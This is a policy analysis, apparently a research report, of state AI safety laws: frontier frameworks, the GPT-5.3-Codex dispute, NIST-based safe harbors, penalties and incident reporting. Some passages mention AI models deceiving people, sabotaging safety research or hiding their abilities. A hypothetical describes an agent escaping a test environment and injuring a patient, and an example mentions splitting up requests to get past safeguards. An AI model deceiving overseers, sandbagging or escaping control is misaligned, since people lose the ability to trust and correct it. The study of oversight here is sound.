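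The most detailed public grading of AI companies in 2026 is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. This suggests that the laws helped, although nobody can separate California's influence from Europe's.

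The reviewers still concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth." Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. At OpenAI, company leaders could override the internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports overall grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a failing grade for xAI.

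These grades are poor evidence of lawbreaking. They cover much more than frameworks, and they measure companies against the experts' view of good practice, while SB 53 holds companies to their own promises. The finding about xAI may matter legally, however, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments as part of the decision to release a model. If xAI's framework has no such procedure, the attorney general could argue that it is incomplete.

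### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation that a company had broken its own framework came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

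OpenAI denied any violation. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

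The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

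OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, since a model that cannot work for long without a person has fewer chances to go badly wrong. But the explanation is less persuasive because the company gave it only when it released the model that depended on that reading. The allegation remains unproven, and Nolan's account quotes too little of the framework to settle what the framework meant.

The dispute shows that SB 53 lacks a rule for interpreting an unclear framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already noted that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear." A court might borrow the contract-law principle that unclear wording counts against the party that wrote it. This principle would suit frameworks well because the developer is the only author and can fix an unclear sentence at any time. If courts instead defer to the developer's reading, the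 developer could use any ambiguity as a defense.

The dispute also shows how little the law requires. If OpenAI had rewritten the disputed passage before the release, the Midas Project would have had no case, even though the model and its safeguards would have been the same. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

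### Do the laws reward vague promises?

Suppose one developer promises to ask each model 500 questions about chemical weapons and not to release it if it gives useful answers to more than five. Another developer, with an equally capable model, promises "appropriate testing" and will release a model once its leaders consider the risk acceptable. If both models give useful answers to six questions and both developers release them, the first has broken the law by breaking its promise, and the second probably has not. A lawyer would then advise the first developer to make its promises as vague as the second's.

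Companies do have this incentive, but the evidence that it has already changed what they write is mixed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. That fits the objection, but competition would produce the same result without any law, and some of the companies made their promises conditional on what competitors do.

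Voluntary policies had the same weakness. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, but only xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. So legal risk is unlikely to be the main reason frameworks avoid numbers. A good part of the reason is probably that nobody knows which number would show that a model is dangerous.

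The example of xAI also shows that a precise promise needs a consequence as well as a number. Its policy was among the most quantitative, yet the safety index found nothing that connected its thresholds to a decision. A company that writes "We aim to keep scores below 20 percent" commits itself to very little. Someone could check and enforce the promise if it instead read "We will not release a model that scores above 20 percent until the safety committee has approved new safeguards in writing."

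How much detail the law should require is still partly undecided. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, counts this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The title suggests one answer, that a company's framework should be detailed enough for an informed outsider to tell whether the company followed it. The promise about 500 questions meets that standard, while "appropriate testing" is too vague to check.

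New York is best placed to apply such a rule. Its office could require each framework to identify, for every threshold, the result that counts as crossing it, the test that measures it, the safeguards that follow and the person who can stop a release. The office would only have to check that the company had specified a number of test questions, not decide whether 500 was the right number. Publishing some details could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass a known test, but the laws already allow redactions for public safety, and an auditor could check the redacted parts.

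One argument against going that far is that developers need flexibility. A company may discover that its test is useless two months after committing to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible law whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The need for flexibility is a good reason to let developers change their frameworks easily, but a weaker reason to let them write frameworks that commit to nothing.

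Requiring detail would not affect the developer with the 20 questions, because its framework is already precise. A law can prohibit weak frameworks only if someone other than the company sets a minimum standard. ARI argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them," and its blueprint for federal law would hold every published framework to minimum federal standards and have independent reviewers check compliance. The European Union already has a similar system, in which a developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires it to submit a framework meeting specified risk-management criteria to the EU's AI Office.

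Colorado sets a minimum in a third way, by requiring a program to be reasonable considering a recognized standard. This could work for frontier models once a recognized standard defines adequate testing for weapons risks. A minimum of any kind will be harder to pass than a requirement of detail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the most burdensome state proposals on frontier models have failed while more moderate ones have become law. Industry opposition may be softening, though. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards," as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

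## Safe harbors tied to NIST standards

Colorado used the NIST AI RMF both to set a minimum for companies and to protect those that meet it. The frontier laws require large developers to describe how they use recognized standards but give them no defense for following those standards. The protections in these laws mostly spare developers from reporting the same information twice.

### Three forms of protection

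Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes one fact once a company has proved another. Under the text the Colorado General Assembly adopted in 2024, courts would have presumed that a developer or deployer used reasonable care if it complied with the section of the act that applied to it and with any rules the attorney general made. The attorney general could still have tried to prove that the company was careless.

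The act would have required the software firm in Denver to document how it had tested its ranking tool, but it did not prescribe a test. If the firm had given the hospital group every required document, including an honest statement that two employees had reviewed 50 applications, it could have claimed the presumption. The attorney general could have overcome the presumption by showing that any competent vendor would have compared the scores of men and women with similar qualifications.

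This presumption would probably have helped companies less than it seems to. A state that sues over carelessness normally has to prove it anyway, so the presumption would mainly have stopped the attorney general from relying on a bad result alone. The wording was also circular, because the section a company had to comply with to get the presumption included the duty of care itself. A court would presumably have looked only at the section's more specific requirements.

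An affirmative defense applies after the state has shown a violation. The company can then avoid liability by proving further facts, and Colorado explicitly put the burden of proving them on the company.

A deemed compliance provision treats a company that meets a specified condition as having complied with the law, so there is no violation to excuse. The Colorado AI Act treated insurers as fully compliant if they were subject to the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms and consumer data. It treated banks the same way if a regulator examined them under guidance that was at least as strict as the act and required regular audits and action against discrimination. An insurer that broke the insurance rules would have been accountable under insurance law but would still have complied with the act, because it only had to be subject to those rules.

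| Form | What the company must prove | What the state can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | That it met the listed requirements | Prove that it was careless anyway |
| Affirmative defense | Every element of the defense | Dispute the company's proof |
| Deemed compliance | That it qualifies for the alternative and, in most versions, follows it | Show that it does not |

Colorado's presumption and defense applied only when the attorney general sued under the act. If a rejected applicant had sued the hospital group under an older discrimination law, neither would have helped the group.

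### "Or" and "and" in the Colorado AI Act

Colorado's presumption did not depend on NIST. The act referred to the NIST AI RMF in its rule on risk-management programs and in its affirmative defense, both times together with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the NIST AI RMF has no certification.

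A deployer's program had to be reasonable in light of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act. Reasonableness also depended on the deployer's size and systems, so following NIST closely would not have guaranteed that the program was adequate.

The affirmative defense was more demanding. A company that had found and cured a violation also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the NIST AI RMF *and* ISO/IEC 42001. If the hospital group had built its program on the NIST framework alone, it would not have met this requirement, even though that framework was an accepted benchmark. The law also allowed "another" recognized framework that was strict enough, but that word most naturally excludes the two already named, so the NIST framework alone probably would not have qualified. The "and" may have been a drafting mistake. The attorney general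 could have solved the problem by designating the NIST AI RMF as sufficient by itself.

Compliance with the NIST AI RMF is also hard to define because NIST wrote the framework as a set of outcomes that organizations adapt to their needs, not as a checklist. A company and the attorney general could have read the same records and disagreed about whether the company had complied. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 would have been much easier to prove.

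Defenses of this kind are older than state AI laws. In 2018, Ohio gave businesses an affirmative defense to certain data breach lawsuits if their security programs reasonably conformed to a recognized standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Tennessee created a similar defense for privacy in 2023. Colorado therefore had models for its defense, although Ohio's applies to private lawsuits and Colorado's would not have.

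### The Texas defense

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, HB 149, has both a presumption and a defense, and companies can get either more easily than in Colorado. Texas courts must presume that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter," even if the person has done nothing to qualify for the presumption. HB 149 contains no general duty of reasonable care, so the clause is probably left over from an earlier bill that was closer to Colorado's.

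Under the defense, a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile (a 2024 supplement to the NIST AI RMF) or another recognized framework.

Suppose a manager in Houston secretly sets a hiring tool to reject everyone over 50. If the employer discovers this through an internal review, it has a defense only if it substantially complies with the profile or a similar framework. The standard is irrelevant if the employer instead learns of it from a rejected applicant's complaint.

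Law firms read this clause differently. DLA Piper (2025) lists substantial compliance with the profile as a separate safe harbor. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition for companies that discover a violation themselves. The second reading fits the statute better because the NIST clause appears in a list of ways to discover a violation. The clause therefore doesn't protect a company that follows NIST but discovers no violation.

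Texas requires less than Colorado, since substantial compliance with a single framework is enough. Its choice of the Generative AI Profile is odd because the profile concerns systems that produce text, images and other content, while many hiring tools only produce scores. The profile also covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the Texas law refers companies to NIST guidance on a danger that the frontier laws address without naming any NIST document.

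### What the frontier laws contain instead

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover its use of national and international standards, as do the New York and Illinois laws. None of the three laws makes following such standards a legal defense.

In California, promising to follow a standard can even increase a developer's legal risk. If a developer writes in its framework that it will follow the NIST AI RMF and then doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking the framework. In Colorado, following the NIST AI RMF could have helped to excuse a violation.

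All three laws have a deemed-compliance rule for the public report that accompanies a new model. A developer can put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, which is a longer technical report on a model and its safety tests. The larger document must still contain all the required information. Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable. That requirement is in a separate paragraph that the rule on system cards does not refer to, so an Illinois developer may have to check the format of its card as well as the contents.

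California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own incident reporting. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares to the office that it intends to use the substitute, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it follows the federal text.

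Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) calls this a safe harbor. The term is fair, but the protection is narrow because the developer must still publish a framework and a report on each new model. A developer that chooses the federal rule also violates state law if it breaks that rule, a risk that the insurers in Colorado did not have.

Suppose, for example, that the federal government requires reports within 48 hours and California accepts that rule as an alternative to its ordinary 15-day deadline. A developer chooses the federal rule, then takes 60 hours to report that someone has stolen a model and used it to injure a person. The developer has broken SB 53, even though the report would have met California's ordinary deadline.

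The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amended RAISE Act, has nearly the same rule, but it also requires a developer that reports under a federal rule to send a copy to New York's office at the same time. California does not require a copy, so its officials might not learn of an incident that the developer properly reported to federal authorities, and they might have trouble noticing a late report.

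| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state designate a federal rule? | No, but it may | No, but it may | Yes |
| What must the federal rule require? | Incident reporting at least equivalent to the state's | Incident reporting at least equivalent to the state's | Equivalent incident reporting and independent audits |
| What can it replace? | The state's incident-reporting section | The duty to report incidents, but the state gets copies | Potentially the whole act |

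Illinois requires more of the federal rule and offers developers more in return. The rule must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act and must require independent audits of a large developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. A developer that follows such a rule complies with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standard. It is unclear how much of the Act this covers. A federal rule on testing and audits might not mention whistleblowers, and a court should be reluctant to let it replace the state's protections for them.

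Under the Illinois rule, the state's emergency management agency "shall" designate at least one federal rule, but there may not be one that qualifies. The sensible reading is that the agency must act once a suitable rule exists. If a designated federal rule becomes too weak, California and New York must revoke the designation, which ends the protection. Illinois only requires its agency to update the guidance on its website, and does not clearly state what happens to a developer that has already declared its choice.

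It is unclear whether California has designated any federal rule. In New York and Illinois, a designation could not protect anyone before the laws begin in January 2027. The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models would be an obvious candidate, but an agency would need to read it first. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still secret. The order behind it asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Such early access would not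 by itself be equivalent to a duty to report incidents.

California's federal substitute resembles Colorado's clause on banks more than Colorado's NIST defense. The substitute and the bank clause both accept another government's rules if those rules are at least as strict as the state's own. This arrangement is common where state and federal law overlap, so the similarity is weak evidence that California copied it from Colorado.

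### Why the NIST defense did not carry over

The defense of having followed NIST's advice is of little use under the frontier laws because they lack a duty of reasonable care. Colorado's attorney general could have accused a company of managing its risks badly, and the company could sensibly have replied that it had followed that advice. Under SB 53, a developer would usually be accused of failing to publish a framework, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own rules, and following good general advice does not answer any of these narrower accusations.

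That cannot be the whole explanation, because SB 1047 included a duty of care and still had no NIST defense. The bill required developers to consider guidance from NIST and other standard-setting bodies, but gave them no legal protection for following it. So California's legislators had chosen a weaker role for standards before they dropped the duty of care.

The available standards were probably part of the reason. When Ohio created its defense, businesses could use detailed security controls that specialists had refined for years. Frontier developers had the NIST AI RMF, which explains how to organize risk management but leaves the hardest decision to the company.

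### Four functions and one question about biological weapons

The NIST AI RMF groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A large developer might use them to decide whether its new model gives so much help with biological weapons that it should not be released.

Under the "govern" function, the company assigns responsibilities, writes policies and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It might set up a safety committee and require the chief executive to sign every release decision. NIST recommends clear lines of authority and executive responsibility for decisions about risk. A company could do all this without giving the safety committee the power to stop a release.

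To "map" the risk, the company works out who might misuse the model and how. It may be most worried about someone with a biology degree who wants to grow a known virus but keeps failing at practical laboratory steps. The company would then examine which of those steps people can already learn about through a search engine, whether users will be able to download the model's weights, and how easily someone could get around the model's safeguards.

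The company now has to "measure" how much the model helps. It recruits 100 people with basic training in biology and asks them to plan a harmless experiment that takes similar skills. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model with its safeguards switched off. Six of the 50 people without the model (12 percent) produce a workable plan, compared with 15 of the 50 with it (30 percent). The model has raised the success rate by 18 percentage points.

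That figure is uncertain because the groups were so small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 34 points. Nobody knows how well a plan for a harmless experiment predicts success with a weapon. NIST advises organizations to document what they cannot measure and to involve assessors who did not build the system, which would reveal these limits but not remove them.

Finally, the company must "manage" the risk by deciding whether to release the model, improve its safeguards and test again, or hold it back. If catastrophic risks are present, the NIST AI RMF advises the company to stop development and deployment safely until it can manage them sufficiently. But the framework does not define how likely a catastrophe must be before this advice applies, and it leaves each organization to set its own risk tolerance.

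One developer could therefore set its limit at 10 points and withhold its model, while a competitor with the same results sets its limit at 25 points and releases its model. Both could produce excellent records for all four functions. A defense based on the NIST AI RMF would protect both developers, even though the second one's model might have made an attack considerably easier.

The same framework is more useful for discrimination because employers can find a benchmark elsewhere, while there is no accepted benchmark for the 18 points. In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. In Denver, 5 percent of women and 15 percent of men advanced, so the women's rate was one-third of the men's. Under the rule, the hospital group has a problem to explain, though the rule does not settle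 whether the gap is unlawful.

### Standards for frontier models in 2026

According to a notice now on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST is revising the framework, and the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The known instructions for the revision therefore have little to do with catastrophic risk.

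This revision also exposes a weakness in the laws that cite NIST. Colorado's act referred to the "latest version" of the NIST AI RMF, and Texas's refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. This wording keeps the statutes from relying on obsolete guidance, but it lets a federal administration change the content of a state defense. Colorado could have ended up excusing discrimination violations based on a document from which the federal government had removed material on diversity. A state that tied a frontier safe harbor to NIST would face the same problem if a later administration weakened the guidance on weapons.

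NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, is the body best placed to write a frontier standard. In January 2025, when it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it published a second draft of guidelines on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The guidelines covered relevant risks, including biological weapons, and contained advice for developers on managing them, but did not set a level at which a model becomes too dangerous.

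In the summer of 2026, NIST worked mainly on better measurement. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data could make the results more trustworthy, because developers cannot train their models on test questions they have never seen. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) reports that NIST also published a draft four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations, with comments due by October 6. The draft is meant as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. That is sensible for most users of AI, who have very different needs, but a safe harbor for frontier developers would need some tests that are the same for everyone.

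An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, assigned roles and regular reviews. The standard has no threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, so a certified company could still release a model that others would consider reckless.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to a frontier standard. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, explain in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. Developers can use the code to show compliance with the EU AI Act, so it already works as a kind of safe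 harbor.

Even the code lets the developer propose the tiers, so the companies with limits of 10 and 25 points could both sign it. But each would have to justify its limit to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge a poor justification. The code thus relies on a regulator's judgment where there is not yet a scientific basis for a specific limit.

### Whether a future law should include a safe harbor

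The best argument for a safe harbor is that it could offset the incentive to write vague frameworks. If meeting a demanding outside standard protected a developer in court, its lawyers would have a reason to recommend that standard. The protection would matter most in negligence suits, where courts may judge a developer's precautions in hindsight. A shared standard could also replace some of the states' separate requirements.

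However, a badly chosen standard would do more harm when it covers catastrophic risk than when it covers discrimination. If a hiring standard overlooks a kind of bias, investigators can find the bias in hiring results, and the standard's writers can correct the next edition. An attacker needs to find only one method that a weapons standard overlooks. Companies that had passed the official tests would have less reason to look for that method, and the first sign of a mistake could be 60 deaths. Developers would also have a strong interest in keeping the standard easy to meet, and they employ many of the experts who would help write it.

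The seriousness of this objection depends on the form of the protection. Suppose a developer passes a standard test of 500 questions about nerve agents, and an attacker then defeats its safeguards by splitting up a request, as in the earlier example. If the law deems the developer to have used reasonable care, the victims' families lose, even if the developer's own engineers had warned about this method a month earlier. If the law instead creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the families could use that warning to show that the developer was careless. The developer would still be protected if nobody in the field had known of the method.

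A rebuttable presumption is therefore the better choice for frontier models, but states should wait to adopt one until there is a standard that a developer can clearly fail. That standard would need common tests, a limit that the developer doesn't set, and an independent check of the results. The Illinois audits and the verification organizations that California plans to approve could eventually provide the check. The NIST AI RMF provides neither the tests nor the limit, so a defense based on it today would mostly reward developers for good documentation.

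## Enforcement by the attorney general alone

Under the Colorado AI Act, only the state's attorney general could have sued companies, and the same office would have received their reports and written the rules. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois also let only the attorney general sue for the main penalties, but they give much of the related work to others. An emergency agency or a financial regulator receives the reports, and California lets employees sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger.

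### Other possible enforcers

District attorneys, who are local prosecutors, are the closest alternative to an attorney general. If they could also enforce the law, one office might take a case that another has no time for. But few of them have staff who understand AI, and each might interpret the same vague duty differently.

A regulator is an agency with continuing responsibility for an industry. It can usually write rules, demand information and impose some fines without first going to court, so it may notice a problem before anyone has a case to bring. It also costs money every year, whether or not problems arise.

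Private suits cost the state little, because the people a company has wronged, or their lawyers, do the work. They also don't depend on an official's priorities. But lawyers choose cases by how much they are likely to pay, so a trivial violation that affects a million people may attract more suits than a serious one that hasn't hurt anybody yet.

### Colorado's clause and its successors

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, as the Senate received it in April 2024, gave the attorney general and district attorneys "exclusive authority" to enforce it. The bill treated a violation as an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, which ordinarily lets the attorney general, district attorneys and injured consumers sue. The bill excluded consumers, and the final act also excluded district attorneys.

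Consistency is a plausible reason for that change. Nobody had yet applied "reasonable care" to algorithmic discrimination, and prosecutors in more than 20 judicial districts could have disagreed about what it required. But if the attorney general had been too busy to investigate the hospital group in Denver, the city's district attorney could not have used the act against it.

Both versions barred private suits over violations. The final act also preserved every right and claim that people had under other law. A woman whom the ranking tool had wrongly placed 200th could therefore have sued the hospital group for sex discrimination under an older statute. She could not have sued the group for failing to tell her about the tool or for skipping its impact assessment. At most, her lawyer could have offered the lack of an assessment as evidence in the discrimination case.

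California's clause is narrower than Colorado's. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General." The clause reserves only that penalty to the attorney general, and SB 53 has no general ban on private suits.

Violations of SB 53 may still support claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts let plaintiffs base a claim under that law on the violation of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue. District attorneys, some city attorneys, and private people who have lost money or property can bring such claims. The word "only" in SB 53 is probably better read as barring these plaintiffs from seeking the $1 million penalty but not from suing under the Unfair Competition Law, because the act also preserves all existing remedies. A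 company would argue that the word bars both.

New York's act, as published by the New York State Senate, provides that the attorney general "may" sue for a penalty and that nothing in the act creates a private right of action. The enforcement clause does not use the word "only" or "exclusive," but the practical result is close to Colorado's, except that a New York state office can impose some smaller penalties itself.

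### What a violation can cost

The maximum penalty depends heavily on how violations are counted. Colorado's consumer protection law allows up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer or transaction separately. If the hospital group had told none of its 600 applicants about the ranking tool, the maximum would have been $12 million, though a court would be unlikely to impose that much for a first offense. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident therefore faces at most $1 million if a court counts the missing report as one violation, however many people the incident injured.

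New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a developer promises to ask a model 500 test questions but asks only 200, falsely reports that it followed its framework, and later fails to report an incident. The maximum for these three violations would be $3 million in California. It would be $7 million in either New York or Illinois if the second and third violations count as "subsequent" when the attorney general raises all three in one lawsuit. New York's text is unclear on this. The company could argue that a violation is subsequent only after a court has penalized an earlier one, which would reduce the maximum in New York to $3 million.

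Earlier drafts set much higher penalties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a cut in SB 53's maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million, among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have tied some penalties to the cost of training, so a first violation that caused a death could have cost the developer up to $50 million if the model cost $500 million to train. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the California law to technology industry lobbying.

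A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If a proper test would delay a release by a month, paying the penalty could be cheaper than testing. The threat of bad publicity, or of negligence suits that cite the violation as evidence, will often deter such a company more than the penalty does.

The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to large developers, so neither act sets a penalty for a smaller frontier developer that ignores its duties. California's attorney general could try suing such a developer under the Unfair Competition Law, and New York's attorney general can seek court orders against any business that repeatedly breaks the law.

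Colorado's consumer protection law also lets the attorney general ask a judge to order a company to stop what it is doing. The enforcement sections of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act provide only for monetary penalties. An attorney general who learns that a developer is about to release a model without the tests it promised can seek a penalty under these acts, but would need another law to stop the release.

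### The reports that lead to enforcement

An attorney general can act only on violations that come to light, and many will come to light through companies' own reports.

| | Colorado AI Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | Discrimination it has discovered | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
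| Who receives the report | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency |
| Ordinary deadline | 90 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | None | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

In Colorado, companies would have sent reports directly to the attorney general, who could sue them. This would have made enforcement easier, but it also would have given companies a reason not to check for discrimination. A hospital group that compared its rates for men and women and found 15 and 5 percent would have had to report the result, but it could have avoided reporting by never making the comparison. The act's yearly reviews were partly a response to this incentive.

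Under the frontier laws, companies send incident reports to an office other than the attorney general, who enforces the laws. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it is a sensible first recipient for news that a model has escaped control, but it cannot sue. Under SB 53, it "may" send incident reports to appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't have to send them to the attorney general. New York's office "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general.

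New York's original act was more direct, because developers would have sent reports to both the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division (DLA Piper, 2025). Both could also have seen the unredacted version of a developer's safety protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act requires developers only to keep the information they redact, so the attorney general would have to demand it in an investigation.

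The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from when a developer discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Suppose an engineer finds on a Monday that an agent has escaped a test environment and disrupted a hospital's network, injuring a patient. The logs are strong evidence that the company's model was responsible, but the company spends two weeks confirming it. In New York the report is due on Thursday. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it finished checking, and report it as late as 29 days after the engineer found it. If other patients are still in serious danger, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

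In both states, an incident report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. An official would have to ask for more information to determine whether the developer had also broken its framework. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

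California's summaries of risk from internal use are even less likely to reach a prosecutor. Large developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets the office pass on documents mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not these summaries. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to send a summary, but may have no routine way to learn that one is missing. New York's office must consider forwarding both summaries and incident reports.

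Both states exempt all these documents from their public records laws. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post, emphasizes the exemption for the New York reports. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a report could explain how to repeat an attack. But if only one official can act on a report and nobody outside the government can read it, the public cannot tell whether that official is ignoring violations.

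Sharing reports among states would reduce this problem a little, because an attorney general in Illinois might act on something New York officials had overlooked. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

### How New York divides the work

Of the three states, only New York gives a financial regulator powers under its frontier AI law. Section 1427 of the amended act lets the attorney general sue over missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework. Section 1428 requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its work. Section 1429 lets that office make rules.

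A developer registers by filing the disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years and whenever ownership of the model or other important information changes. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. The threshold for a publicly traded company is 50 percent, so most will have nobody to name. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can notice when one is missing.

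The fees give the office a budget that doesn't depend on annual appropriations. Each large developer pays a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the act, but the act does not specify whether shares are based on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million, as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

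After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it goes without a required statement or leaves false information uncorrected. It can also collect unpaid fees. A year without registering would cost $365,000 in fines, which a large developer could easily afford. But the attorney general could probably sue over the same failure, since the act requires the statement and section 1428 leaves other penalties available.

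The office cannot fine a developer for breaking its framework or concealing an incident, so for those violations it must persuade the attorney general to sue. The attorney general depends on the office for most of the evidence. This arrangement lets people who read frameworks every week develop expertise while a separate official decides whether a violation deserves a lawsuit. It could fail if each side waits for the other to act, but it still improves on California's system, in which no agency has the explicit job of checking whether frameworks comply with the law.

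The office's power to make rules could matter more than its fines. Besides rules that implement the act, it may consider new requirements to report or publish information, such as follow-up information after an incident or copies of frameworks, but it probably could not require new safeguards. When Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, she also suggested that the state could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A rule that made developers disclose whether they had one would fit section 1429, but requiring them to build one would most likely take a new statute.

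The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the original act shifted too much authority from the legislature to the attorney general and executive agencies. The amendment partly met this objection by reducing what the attorney general can seek in court, but it also gave an agency rulemaking powers that the attorney general never had under the original act.

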